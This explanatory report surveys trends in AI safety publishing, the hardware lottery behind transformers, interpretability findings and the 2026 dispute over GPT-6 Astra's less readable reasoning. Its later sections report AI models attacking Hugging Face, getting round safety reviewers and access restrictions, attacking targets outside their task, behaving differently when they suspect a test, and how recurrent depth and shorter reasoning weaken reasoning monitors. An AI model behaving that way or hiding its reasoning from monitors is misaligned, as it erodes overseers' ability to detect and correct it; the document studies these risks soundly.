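These studies measure variety, and a field can become less varied while paying more attention to safety. Silva, using a narrow definition of safety, counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, the first year they outnumbered ethics papers (1,213). The conferences also grew a great deal, so safety's share of accepted papers is a better guide. It rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. The steepest rise was from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models a mass-market product.

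The count covers accepted papers from the main programmes of four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva counts a paper as safety research if it tries to align, understand or secure highly capable AI to prevent misuse, catastrophe or a loss of human control. The ethics category covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A third category, reliability, covers robustness and explanation for narrower systems.

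Silva used two stages to limit false positives. A language model first picked out 8,374 possible safety or ethics papers, then followed longer instructions to remove those in which the concern was only a side note, leaving 6,408. When a different language model repeated the work, the two agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage but only 85% in the second. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of the 34 second-stage disagreements. The second stage is less certain, but the upward trend doesn't depend on it, because the number of candidates grew in step with the number of confirmed papers.

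The definitions matter more than these errors. Silva compared the results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified many of the same papers. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller considered safety research, Silva's first stage put 27% under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The two classifications matched for 81% of the ethics papers.

Silva's definition also exaggerates the growth somewhat. It counts a paper on attacks that fool an image classifier as reliability, but a paper on similar attacks against a language model as safety. As researchers switched from image classifiers to language models, some of the same kind of work moved into the safety category. Silva found 549 papers on attacks and robustness over all six years. Even if all of them had appeared in 2025 and we removed them, 733 safety papers would remain for that year, or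 3.6% of the total, and the share would still have grown about sevenfold.

Similarly, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes a shift in research from making models larger and improving basic perception towards safety and control, agents, and systems that combine text with other kinds of data. The paper used language models to group more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025.

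The kind of safety research has changed too. Among the safety papers Silva studied, the share on understanding how models work fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share on attacking, testing or restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. Silva connects the change to the spread of chatbots. But the total grew so fast that these percentages imply an increase in papers on understanding models, from about 19 to more than 400. Agent foundations, which studies the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 18% of safety papers to less than 1%, even though the number of papers rose from about six to about eight. Its share fell because other areas grew, not because theorists left in large numbers.

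### What companies publish about safety

Silva doesn't separate company papers from university papers, so academics studying the companies' products could account for most of the rise. Strauss and colleagues compare the two groups, using 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a keyword filter and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability.

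Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. We would expect the opposite if working for a company simply discouraged safety research. But the five companies include some of the most safety-minded developers, so the result may not hold for the rest of the industry.

Strauss and colleagues are more worried about which safety problems the companies study. Companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, and do little research on what happens once people use the models. Using a second keyword search, Strauss and colleagues found that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers were about high-stakes uses and risks. The gap varies a lot by subject. In the table, a paper with authors from several institutions counts partly towards each.

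| Subject | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
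| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Relative to their output, the companies wrote about false statements and coding errors twice as often as the universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. This is consistent with the idea of externalities, because a customer who pays for code suffers directly if it doesn't work, while most people deceived by a disinformation campaign are not the AI company's customers.

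The pattern is suggestive, but the numbers are small and the other subjects fit it less well. Hospitals and banks buy AI systems and would presumably pay for research that made those systems safer, yet companies wrote relatively little about medicine or finance. Universities may find medical research easier because several of them have medical schools. The keywords are also crude, since only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability, and many of the others may just describe a useful application.

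The focus on work before release has explanations besides profit. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only about 15% to 35% of the papers on testing deal substantially with systems in use, and they found little difference between companies and universities. Academics have no product to protect, but they rarely get access to records of how people use commercial models. Companies have those records but may not want to publish evidence of harm that could help someone sue them. Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of people who worry about existential risk and therefore see the model itself as the main source of danger. In that case, researchers' beliefs would be directing the work, regardless of customer demand.

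Their data also have gaps. OpenAlex, the public database they mainly used, contains no Anthropic papers, so they had to copy these from the company's website. They also appear to have missed OpenAI's paper on using RLHF to make models follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. One missing paper barely affects a count of papers, but including this one would have raised OpenAI's citation total by nearly three-quarters. Comparisons of influence are therefore much less reliable than comparisons of subject.

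### Companies and responsible AI

Ahmed and colleagues studied the 1,771 companies that hold at least one American AI patent, a much larger group than the five leading developers. Between 2010 and 2022, 519 of these companies published AI research, and only 34.5% of those 519 published anything on responsible AI, meaning the ethical and social implications of the technology. Among the 100 companies and 100 universities that publish the most on AI, the companies devoted a smaller share of their AI research to responsible AI than the universities did. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates similar to those of elite universities.

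Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% at ten leading AI conferences but stayed between 20% and 23% at three conferences on responsible AI. Ahmed and colleagues also report that more than 250 companies took part in each of the ten, compared with 33, 28 and 6 at the other three. These company counts are misleading because the average AI conference in their data published over 20 times as many papers, so the difference in how the share of papers changed is better evidence.

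The companies that do take part can be influential. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible-AI conferences had a company author. But company researchers covered fewer subjects, writing more about explaining a system's decisions and less about human rights, moral questions and the environment. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that explainable products help companies satisfy regulators and win customers. A paper questioning whether a company should sell a product at all doesn't offer it those benefits.

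They also used patent citations to check whether the research reaches products. American patents cited 88 company papers on responsible AI, compared with 7,532 on conventional AI. This is weak evidence of neglect, since there are far fewer responsible-AI papers to cite and many safeguards never appear in a patent. IBM, for instance, gave away software tools for detecting and reducing bias.

Companies do less than universities in this study but more in the one by Strauss and colleagues, probably mainly because the two studies count different things. Ahmed and colleagues trained their main classifier on papers from FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, the same three ethics conferences that Silva used. Only 63 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers appeared at those conferences, so the classifier learned to recognise ethics research and may have missed much technical safety work. Ahmed and colleagues' data also end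 in 2022, before most of the growth that Silva found. The Ahmed and Strauss findings are compatible if leading developers publish a good deal of technical safety research while most other companies publish little on either safety or ethics.

### Whether demand affects the choice of safety problems

The growth in safety's share of papers is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that commercial pressure crowds out safety research. The share might have risen even faster without the companies, but paper counts cannot test this. It is at least as plausible that the AI boom caused much of the growth, by giving researchers powerful models to study and the public a reason to care about them.

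The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that demand influences which safety problems people work on. Companies favour accuracy over misinformation as a research topic, and explanation over human rights. Work on testing and restricting chatbots, which any company selling one needs to do, has grown fastest. But interpretability is still the largest subject in Silva's count, with 761 papers, even though its commercial value is uncertain.

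Convenience could produce a similar pattern. About 94% of Silva's safety papers rely on automated measurements, and fewer than 1% use evidence from systems that people use. A researcher can test a hundred ways of tricking a chatbot and report a success rate in a few weeks, but it is much harder to measure progress on preventing a loss of control that has not happened yet. University researchers need publishable results even if they never think about customers. Separating the effect of convenience from that of commercial demand would require comparing companies with universities on problems that are equally easy to measure.

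All of these counts leave out work that companies never publish, which could bias them in either direction. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 10 of which are about safety. If it publishes all 10 but keeps 50 of the others secret to protect its lead, safety will make up 20% of its papers but only 10% of its projects. If it hides safety findings that would embarrass it, its papers will understate its safety work. Both motives seem realistic. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons.

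Some safety work also never becomes a research paper because engineers treat it as part of running the product. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although the large chatbot companies run such systems every day.

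## How hardware and investment favoured one family of models

Most of the safety papers in those surveys are about neural networks, and the recent ones are mainly about transformers. If another method had become dominant, researchers would have had different safety problems to solve. Money helped neural networks become dominant at several points, but the first important customers were video game players, who bought the graphics chips that researchers later used to train these networks.

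### From video games to neural networks

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery*, which argues that existing chips and software can help an idea win even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. In 1963, researchers invented backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each of a network's weights after a wrong prediction. Others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and by 1989 researchers had used it to train image-recognition networks. But by Hooker's count, the field took three decades to accept deep networks, which have many layers, as a promising direction.

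The main obstacle was the amount of arithmetic. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, called a matrix. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices gives a million results. Each result takes 1,000 multiplications, but none depends on the others, so a chip with thousands of simple calculating units can work on thousands at once. An ordinary computer's central processor (CPU) does only a few things at a time and often has to wait for data from memory.

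Some researchers were already calling for parallel chips in the early 1980s. Engineers built several parallel machines but designed most of them for logic programming, the dominant approach to AI at the time, in which people write facts and rules for a computer to apply. This approach is easier to inspect because a person can read the rules, so the hardware lottery has not always favoured the less readable method. The company that made the best-known of these machines went bankrupt after its US military funding ran out. Hooker thinks specialised chips failed in those years because there was no consumer market to pay for them.

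Video games created that market. Drawing a scene on a screen means repeating the same simple calculations for a huge number of pixels, and manufacturers developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to do this. In the 2000s, researchers began training neural networks on the same chips. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats, with one a year later that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

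Chip manufacturing has increasing returns because more sales spread the development cost over more buyers. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million. At $80 million, that is $80 per buyer if a million gamers buy the chip, but $80,000 per buyer if only a thousand laboratories do. Commercial demand therefore helped decide which AI method won, even though it came from gamers rather than buyers of AI.

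### How chips and models came to fit each other

Software and experience brought a second kind of increasing returns. Hooker notes that researchers had few convenient programming tools for neural networks until the 2000s. Each team that wrote such tools made the next team's work easier.

The transformer then made fuller use of GPUs than earlier language models, which were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network must finish processing one word before it starts the next. (Recurrent depth is a different idea, which repeats layers.) During training, a transformer processes all the words in a passage at once, mostly through large matrix multiplications.

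Suppose two methods learn equally well, and each takes 100 hours to train a model on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication accounts for 95 of those hours with method A and 50 with method B.

| Processor | Hours for method A | Hours for method B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 |
| 20 times faster at matrix multiplication | 9.75 | 52.5 |
| 100 times faster at matrix multiplication | 5.95 | 50.5 |

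On the fastest chip, a researcher could run eight experiments with A in the time one takes with B, and might well conclude that A was the better idea.

Capsule networks were invented to correct weaknesses in image recognition, such as trouble with rotated objects. Hooker reports that they run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, because some of their operations are unusual. We can't infer that they would have won on different chips, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

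A third kind of increasing returns, which David called technical interrelatedness, comes from designing chips and models to suit each other. A new chip takes two or three years to develop and, according to Hooker, is worth building only if people will use it for more than three years. Designers therefore aim at methods that companies already use in products. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, added a "Transformer Engine" to its H100 chip in 2022. Researchers also adjust the transformer to suit the chips. *LENS* (2026) proposes replacements for two operations that make up only a small part of a transformer's computation but don't fit hardware built for matrix multiplication. AI customers do influence this stage, because their spending gives chip designers confidence that transformers will last.

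*Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) argues that the hardware lottery speeds up research on methods that fit the chips but may hold back others, such as text diffusion, which produces a rough version of a whole passage and then refines it. Yazdanbakhsh would accept slightly less efficient chips if they could run a wider variety of models.

The chips commit companies to the transformer less than it might seem, because they still mainly multiply matrices and can run any other design that relies on matrix multiplication. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* also finds that GPUs keep their lead over rival chips with equal or better specifications, but this lead protects Nvidia more than any one model architecture.

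### The advantage of being first

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind expects the current paradigm to stay dominant. Here the paradigm means systems that acquire their abilities through learning and search, using more and more computing power and data, which is a broader category than transformers.

They argue that this paradigm has a "first mover advantage" in money and expertise. The cost of training leading models grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and Nvidia became about 30 times larger in five years. In 2023, AI courses on Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments. Much of this investment and expertise would be less useful under a different paradigm.

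Shah and colleagues also expect companies to have less reason to fund alternatives while present methods keep improving. Research on an unproven paradigm is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and its success could make a company's existing data centres and skills less valuable. As in Arthur's model, a technology's lead makes further investment in it more attractive.

Shah and colleagues note, as a counterargument, that the reward for finding a cheaper method grows with the cost of the present one. If costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $8 billion in five years. A method that halved that bill would save $4 billion, enough to develop 50 new chips at $80 million each. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research money. Even if they are wrong, companies would be looking for a cheaper method, and it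 might be no safer, as is possibly the case with recurrent depth.

The same forecast affects safety research at DeepMind, where Shah and colleagues concentrate on safeguards that developers can easily apply to current systems because very capable AI might arrive by 2030. They say that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Safety knowledge therefore also accumulates mainly for the leading method, for reasons that have little to do with customers.

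Machine translation shows how a dominant method can lose its lead. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Google unveiled a statistical system in 2005 that had learned from over a trillion words and used a huge table of phrases and their likely translations. Such systems led the field for about a decade, while the few researchers who tried neural networks attracted little interest. Then GPUs made larger networks practical. Within about two years of the main advances, neural systems were winning the annual translation competitions, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016.

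Neural translation replaced the statistical method, even though the older method had years of investment and a major commercial product behind it. The neural method could use chips that another industry had already paid for, and it was clearly better at what users wanted. A method whose main advantage was safety would lack both. The switch also made translation systems harder to inspect, which evidently did little to slow it. Engineers could look up the phrases behind a bad translation in the statistical system's table, but they cannot do this in a neural network.

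### Whether scale came before customers

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives an account of the company's direction in which customers play no part. He writes that OpenAI became convinced around 2017 that computing power drives progress in AI, after several projects had improved consistently with scale. These included systems that learned by playing against themselves, robots, and recurrent networks for language. The company then looked for far more computing power than it had planned to use and increasingly concentrated on "a small number of very scalable directions". Pachocki says its leaders believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how powerful AI affects the world.

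The timing supports this account. In 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with no commercial product. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019, largely to raise money for computing power, so it seems to have chosen scale first and looked for investors afterwards. The success with recurrent networks also suggests that it believed in scale before it settled on the transformer. Pachocki was writing nine years later, though, and an executive may prefer to describe a company's choices as scientific. Wanting to stay at the frontier is also a competitive motive, even without customers.

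Shah and colleagues describe similar returns to scale in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, even though there was no large market for better Go programs. In vision, convolutional networks look for the same small patterns all over an image. Transformers outperformed them only when trained on far more than a million images. The best method can therefore depend on the budget. A laboratory with little money might sensibly choose a convolutional network, while a rich one would choose a transformer whether its money came from customers or taxpayers.

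Seol (2026), an independent researcher, interprets the same history differently in *The Giant Hippocampus*, arguing that GPU economics made the transformer the easiest option and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Seol would combine several specialised networks, as the brain combines regions with different structures. The argument does not show that such a system would match today's models, but it does point to a weakness in the case for scale. Researchers measured returns to scale on the chips they had, so Method B in the table above would have seemed to scale badly even though it learned just as well.

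Scale and the hardware lottery are therefore compatible explanations, though Hooker underestimated what scale could achieve. In 2020 she compared pursuing human-like intelligence through bigger networks to building a ladder to the moon. Six years later, Pachocki described language models that carry out research projects and are beginning to advance science.

### Whether the losing methods were safer

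The hardware lottery harmed safety only if it held back something easier to align. It may have helped in one respect, because the feature that suited transformers to GPUs also made it easier for developers to monitor a model's reasoning. Shah and colleagues explain that the design that lets transformers train in parallel also limits how much step-by-step reasoning they can do inside the network. To solve a long problem, a transformer has to write out intermediate steps, which people can read. A recurrent network passes a long list of numbers from each word to the next and could in principle do more of its reasoning there.

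Systems built from written rules are easier to read than either kind of network, but Shah and colleagues know of no alternative to the current paradigm, mature or new, that comes close to competing with it. Capsule networks and text diffusion have no obvious safety advantage, but there is a stronger case that two other proposals are safer.

One proposal for safer AI is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use them to answer questions, and both would account for uncertainty. If asked whether a new drug was toxic, the system might give a probability of 30%, but it would not try to make the drug succeed. It could also act as a guardrail for other systems by blocking any action that seemed too likely to cause harm. The paper was a research plan and did not present a working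 system that could compete with the leading models. Scientist AI would still use large neural networks, so a lack of suitable chips is probably not its main obstacle.

The other approach is to build networks that are easier to interpret from the start. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They could then trace how a model performed simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the matching quotation mark. But they estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability.

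Hardware probably explains part of that gap. Hooker noted in 2020 that chips could not take advantage of zeros scattered irregularly through a network, although designers were working on the problem. Sparse networks are therefore perhaps the best candidate for a safety-relevant design that the hardware lottery has held back. We don't know how much of the gap better chips could close, since ordinary networks may make better use of their connections.

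### What researchers have found inside language models

Much of the worry about transformers is that nobody can tell what is happening inside them. Recent work suggests this problem may be smaller than most researchers thought. Researchers had often found neurons that responded to several unrelated things, including one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

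In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the new one. He thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). For Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative signals separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

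Cammarata's work on image models is especially relevant to commercial demand. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements that others had designed to help deep networks learn. He found that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. In this case at least, researchers trying to improve performance unintentionally made a network easier to interpret.

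Other teams have found similar signs in language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions of a model's computations based on neurons can be as compact as those based on sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron responded to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it made the model more likely to write "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

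Knowing what single neurons do is still far from understanding a whole model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. Their sparsity figures came from one model, as inneratom-ai (2026) notes in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions almost unchanged fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Each neuron may be easy to interpret, but explaining a large model's answer involves many more of them.

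*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports two sceptical replies. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. The practical results so far are useful but modest. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely, towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

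A model can also be readable and still have bad aims. Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, which would be a problem for any system that learns. He also finds that progress on alignment has mostly been tied to progress in AI generally. RLHF and the monitoring of written reasoning both grew out of work on the leading models. Nobody has studied a rival method at this scale, so we can't say whether the transformer is harder to align than the alternatives would have been, though the recent evidence mainly makes that less likely.

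### Why the demand for agents is different

Most people who pay for a chatbot don't know or care which architecture it uses, but they can easily tell whether it finishes a job without their help. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Agents have become a large commercial product. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview with Pachocki, covers the "explosive growth of coding agents".

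Suppose a programmer who costs $100 an hour needs five hours to fix a fault. A system that only answers questions might cut this to three hours, saving the employer $200. An agent that fixes the fault with half an hour of supervision saves $450, and one that needs no supervision saves $500. Removing the last human check therefore saves another $50. If removing it also adds a 1% chance of a mistake that costs the employer $10,000, the expected loss is $100, and the employer will keep the check. If the mistake would hurt only outsiders, the employer has no financial reason to keep the check.

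Autonomy also creates new dangers. Shah and colleagues note that an agent with network tools could more easily copy itself out of a company's control, and that developers need to restrict what agents can access. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether a system tries to do its assigned task, from value alignment, whether it follows broader principles when instructions are unclear or conflict. Customers notice failures of goal alignment every day but may never see a failure of value alignment, especially if it harms someone else. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but acted against the spirit of their training in other ways.

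Companies also have reasons to build agents besides customer demand. OpenAI was working on robots and game-playing systems before it had anything to sell. Pachocki says the company now directs its research towards AI that can improve AI, because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. A laboratory without customers might want such agents too, but it would have less reason to put them in thousands of offices or to compete over how little supervision they need.

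Agents should also be easier to give up than the transformer, at least technically. Many are ordinary language models with extra training and access to tools, so a company could offer much the same model as an adviser without replacing its chips. The difficulty would be commercial, because a company that stopped selling agents while its rivals continued would probably lose customers, and businesses that had reorganised their work around agents would have a reason to resist the change.

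## The dispute over readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers adopted the transformer because it worked well on their chips, and readable reasoning was a side effect. A cheaper design could remove that benefit. In September 2026, the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started an argument about whether this had begun to happen.

### Why written reasoning helps with safety

A transformer has to write down intermediate results in long calculations because information passes through its layers in only one direction. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it out as text and reads it again. If a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a calculation with 1,000 consecutive steps takes at least ten passes, and the model must write something between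 them. People can usually understand what it writes because it learned to write from human text.

Developers also train reasoning models in a way that tends to keep this text honest. They mostly reward the final answer rather than the reasoning, so training doesn't directly push models to make their reasoning look innocent. Models that cheat on a task often write that they are going to. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, during coding tasks. They found that reading a model's reasoning can catch cheating far more effectively than monitoring only its actions.

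Investigators relied on the same kind of readable reasoning after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

Written reasoning is still an incomplete record, because a model can leave out things that influenced it and can do easy tasks without writing out any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety when a model could have done the task without it.

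### The warnings before Astra

About forty researchers wrote the 2025 paper, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that they included Pachocki and one of Astra's main critics, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research.

Korbak and colleagues feared that readable reasoning might not last. Heavier training could make it drift away from ordinary English, and training it to look good could make it less truthful. New architectures could also let models reason at length without writing any of it down. One of their examples was a recurrent-depth model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues had published earlier that year. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. But they signed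 as individuals, so the paper did not bind their employers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, gave more specific advice in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until interpretability offers similar insight. That condition rarely holds when a new design saves money. The Forum suggests that a developer might give up a slight gain in capability to avoid making the reasoning much harder to read, but it does not say how large a gain would justify the loss of readability.

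The Forum also warned that "technical and commercial pressures" could make models' reasoning unreadable to people. So the industry's own representatives considered the commercial threat realistic about seven months before anyone reported on Astra's design.

### How recurrent depth works

Suppose a block of layers has learned a rule for finding the square root of 9. It takes a guess, divides 9 by that guess, and averages the result with the guess. The table shows what happens when the first guess is 1.

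| Times the block runs | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 3.0001 |

An ordinary model with only one such block would produce 5. To improve on that, it would have to write down 5, read it back and run the block again, and anyone monitoring it could see each guess. A model with recurrent depth passes 5 straight back into the block, and only 3.0001 comes out as text. (A real block passes on thousands of numbers at once, most of which mean nothing obvious to a person.)

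But an ordinary model could have four copies of the block, one after another. Its three intermediate guesses would also be hidden, so looping hides no more than extra layers would. The looped model just stores one set of weights instead of four. Ouro, a looped model from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs a stack of 48 transformer blocks four times. Raschka explains that this gives it 192 block applications with the weights of only 48 blocks.

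Looping saves memory, but running a block four times still takes about four times as much computation as running it once. It saves computation only if the looped model performs as well as an ordinary model that needs more computation. Kahn's estimate of a 50% to 90% saving is much higher than the result of *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes. *SMELT* compared looped and ordinary models that had the same number of weights and used about the same computation for each token. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less computation in training to reach the same accuracy at predicting text.

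If *SMELT* is right, a rule against looping would mean developers need only about 7% to 22% more computing power for the same performance, not the two to ten times as much that Kahn's figure implies. But *SMELT*'s estimate covers training, and customers' bills depend heavily on the cost of running the finished model.

Companies also have a financial reason to shorten the reasoning, because every token a model writes takes another pass through the network, which adds to running costs. Suppose an ordinary model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, with 100 block applications per token, or 100,000 in total. A looped model that uses 200 per token but writes only 400 tokens needs 80,000. It does 20% less computation, and a monitor has 60% less reasoning to read. A company could get a similar saving by training an ordinary model to write less, so the incentive would remain even if nobody used recurrent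 depth.

### The events of September 2026

On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, then unreleased. The report's source, a person with knowledge of Astra's development, said that the technique had improved the model's performance and would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The report added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the report.

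Some of the first reactions were severe. According to Tech Brew, Greenblatt wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. The Forum's advice was much weaker than a red line, but Adler was right that many researchers had treated readable reasoning as worth protecting.

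Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", released in 2023. This partly reassured several critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, had called the news very bad if true, but then described the design as less bad than he had assumed.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Kahn's article appeared the same day and linked the technique to business customers' complaints about their bills. It quoted nobody at OpenAI who said those complaints had influenced the decision.

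### Less readable but better behaved

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI measured this with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In these tests, one model does a task, and a second model answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether it cheated or whether a hint changed its answer. The second model sees only the first model's reasoning, only its actions, or both.

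Monitors that saw only the reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those that saw everything also did worse, while those that saw only the actions did better. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes almost none. When its reasoning was longer, most of the gap disappeared, but it remained in two tests.

OpenAI also tested controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the style or content of its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. A high score is a bad sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning may also be able to make it misleading. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

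At the same time, several measures of Astra's behaviour improved. The table shows how often each model did something that OpenAI did not want.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
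| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, under the default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI deliberately made many of these situations difficult, so most of the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. The coding test is the most realistic, since it used 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its models. Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34.

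OpenAI relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour in the coding test, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. The true numbers would then be about 81 and 57, and the improvement would be 30% instead of 53%. The monitor's catch rate would have to fall by more than half to explain the whole difference. The first three tests in the table don't have this problem, because they depend on what the models did.

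Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The less a model writes, the harder it is for testers to tell whether it has noticed the test, so the evidence that Astra behaves well also depends partly on readable reasoning.

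The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the Institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

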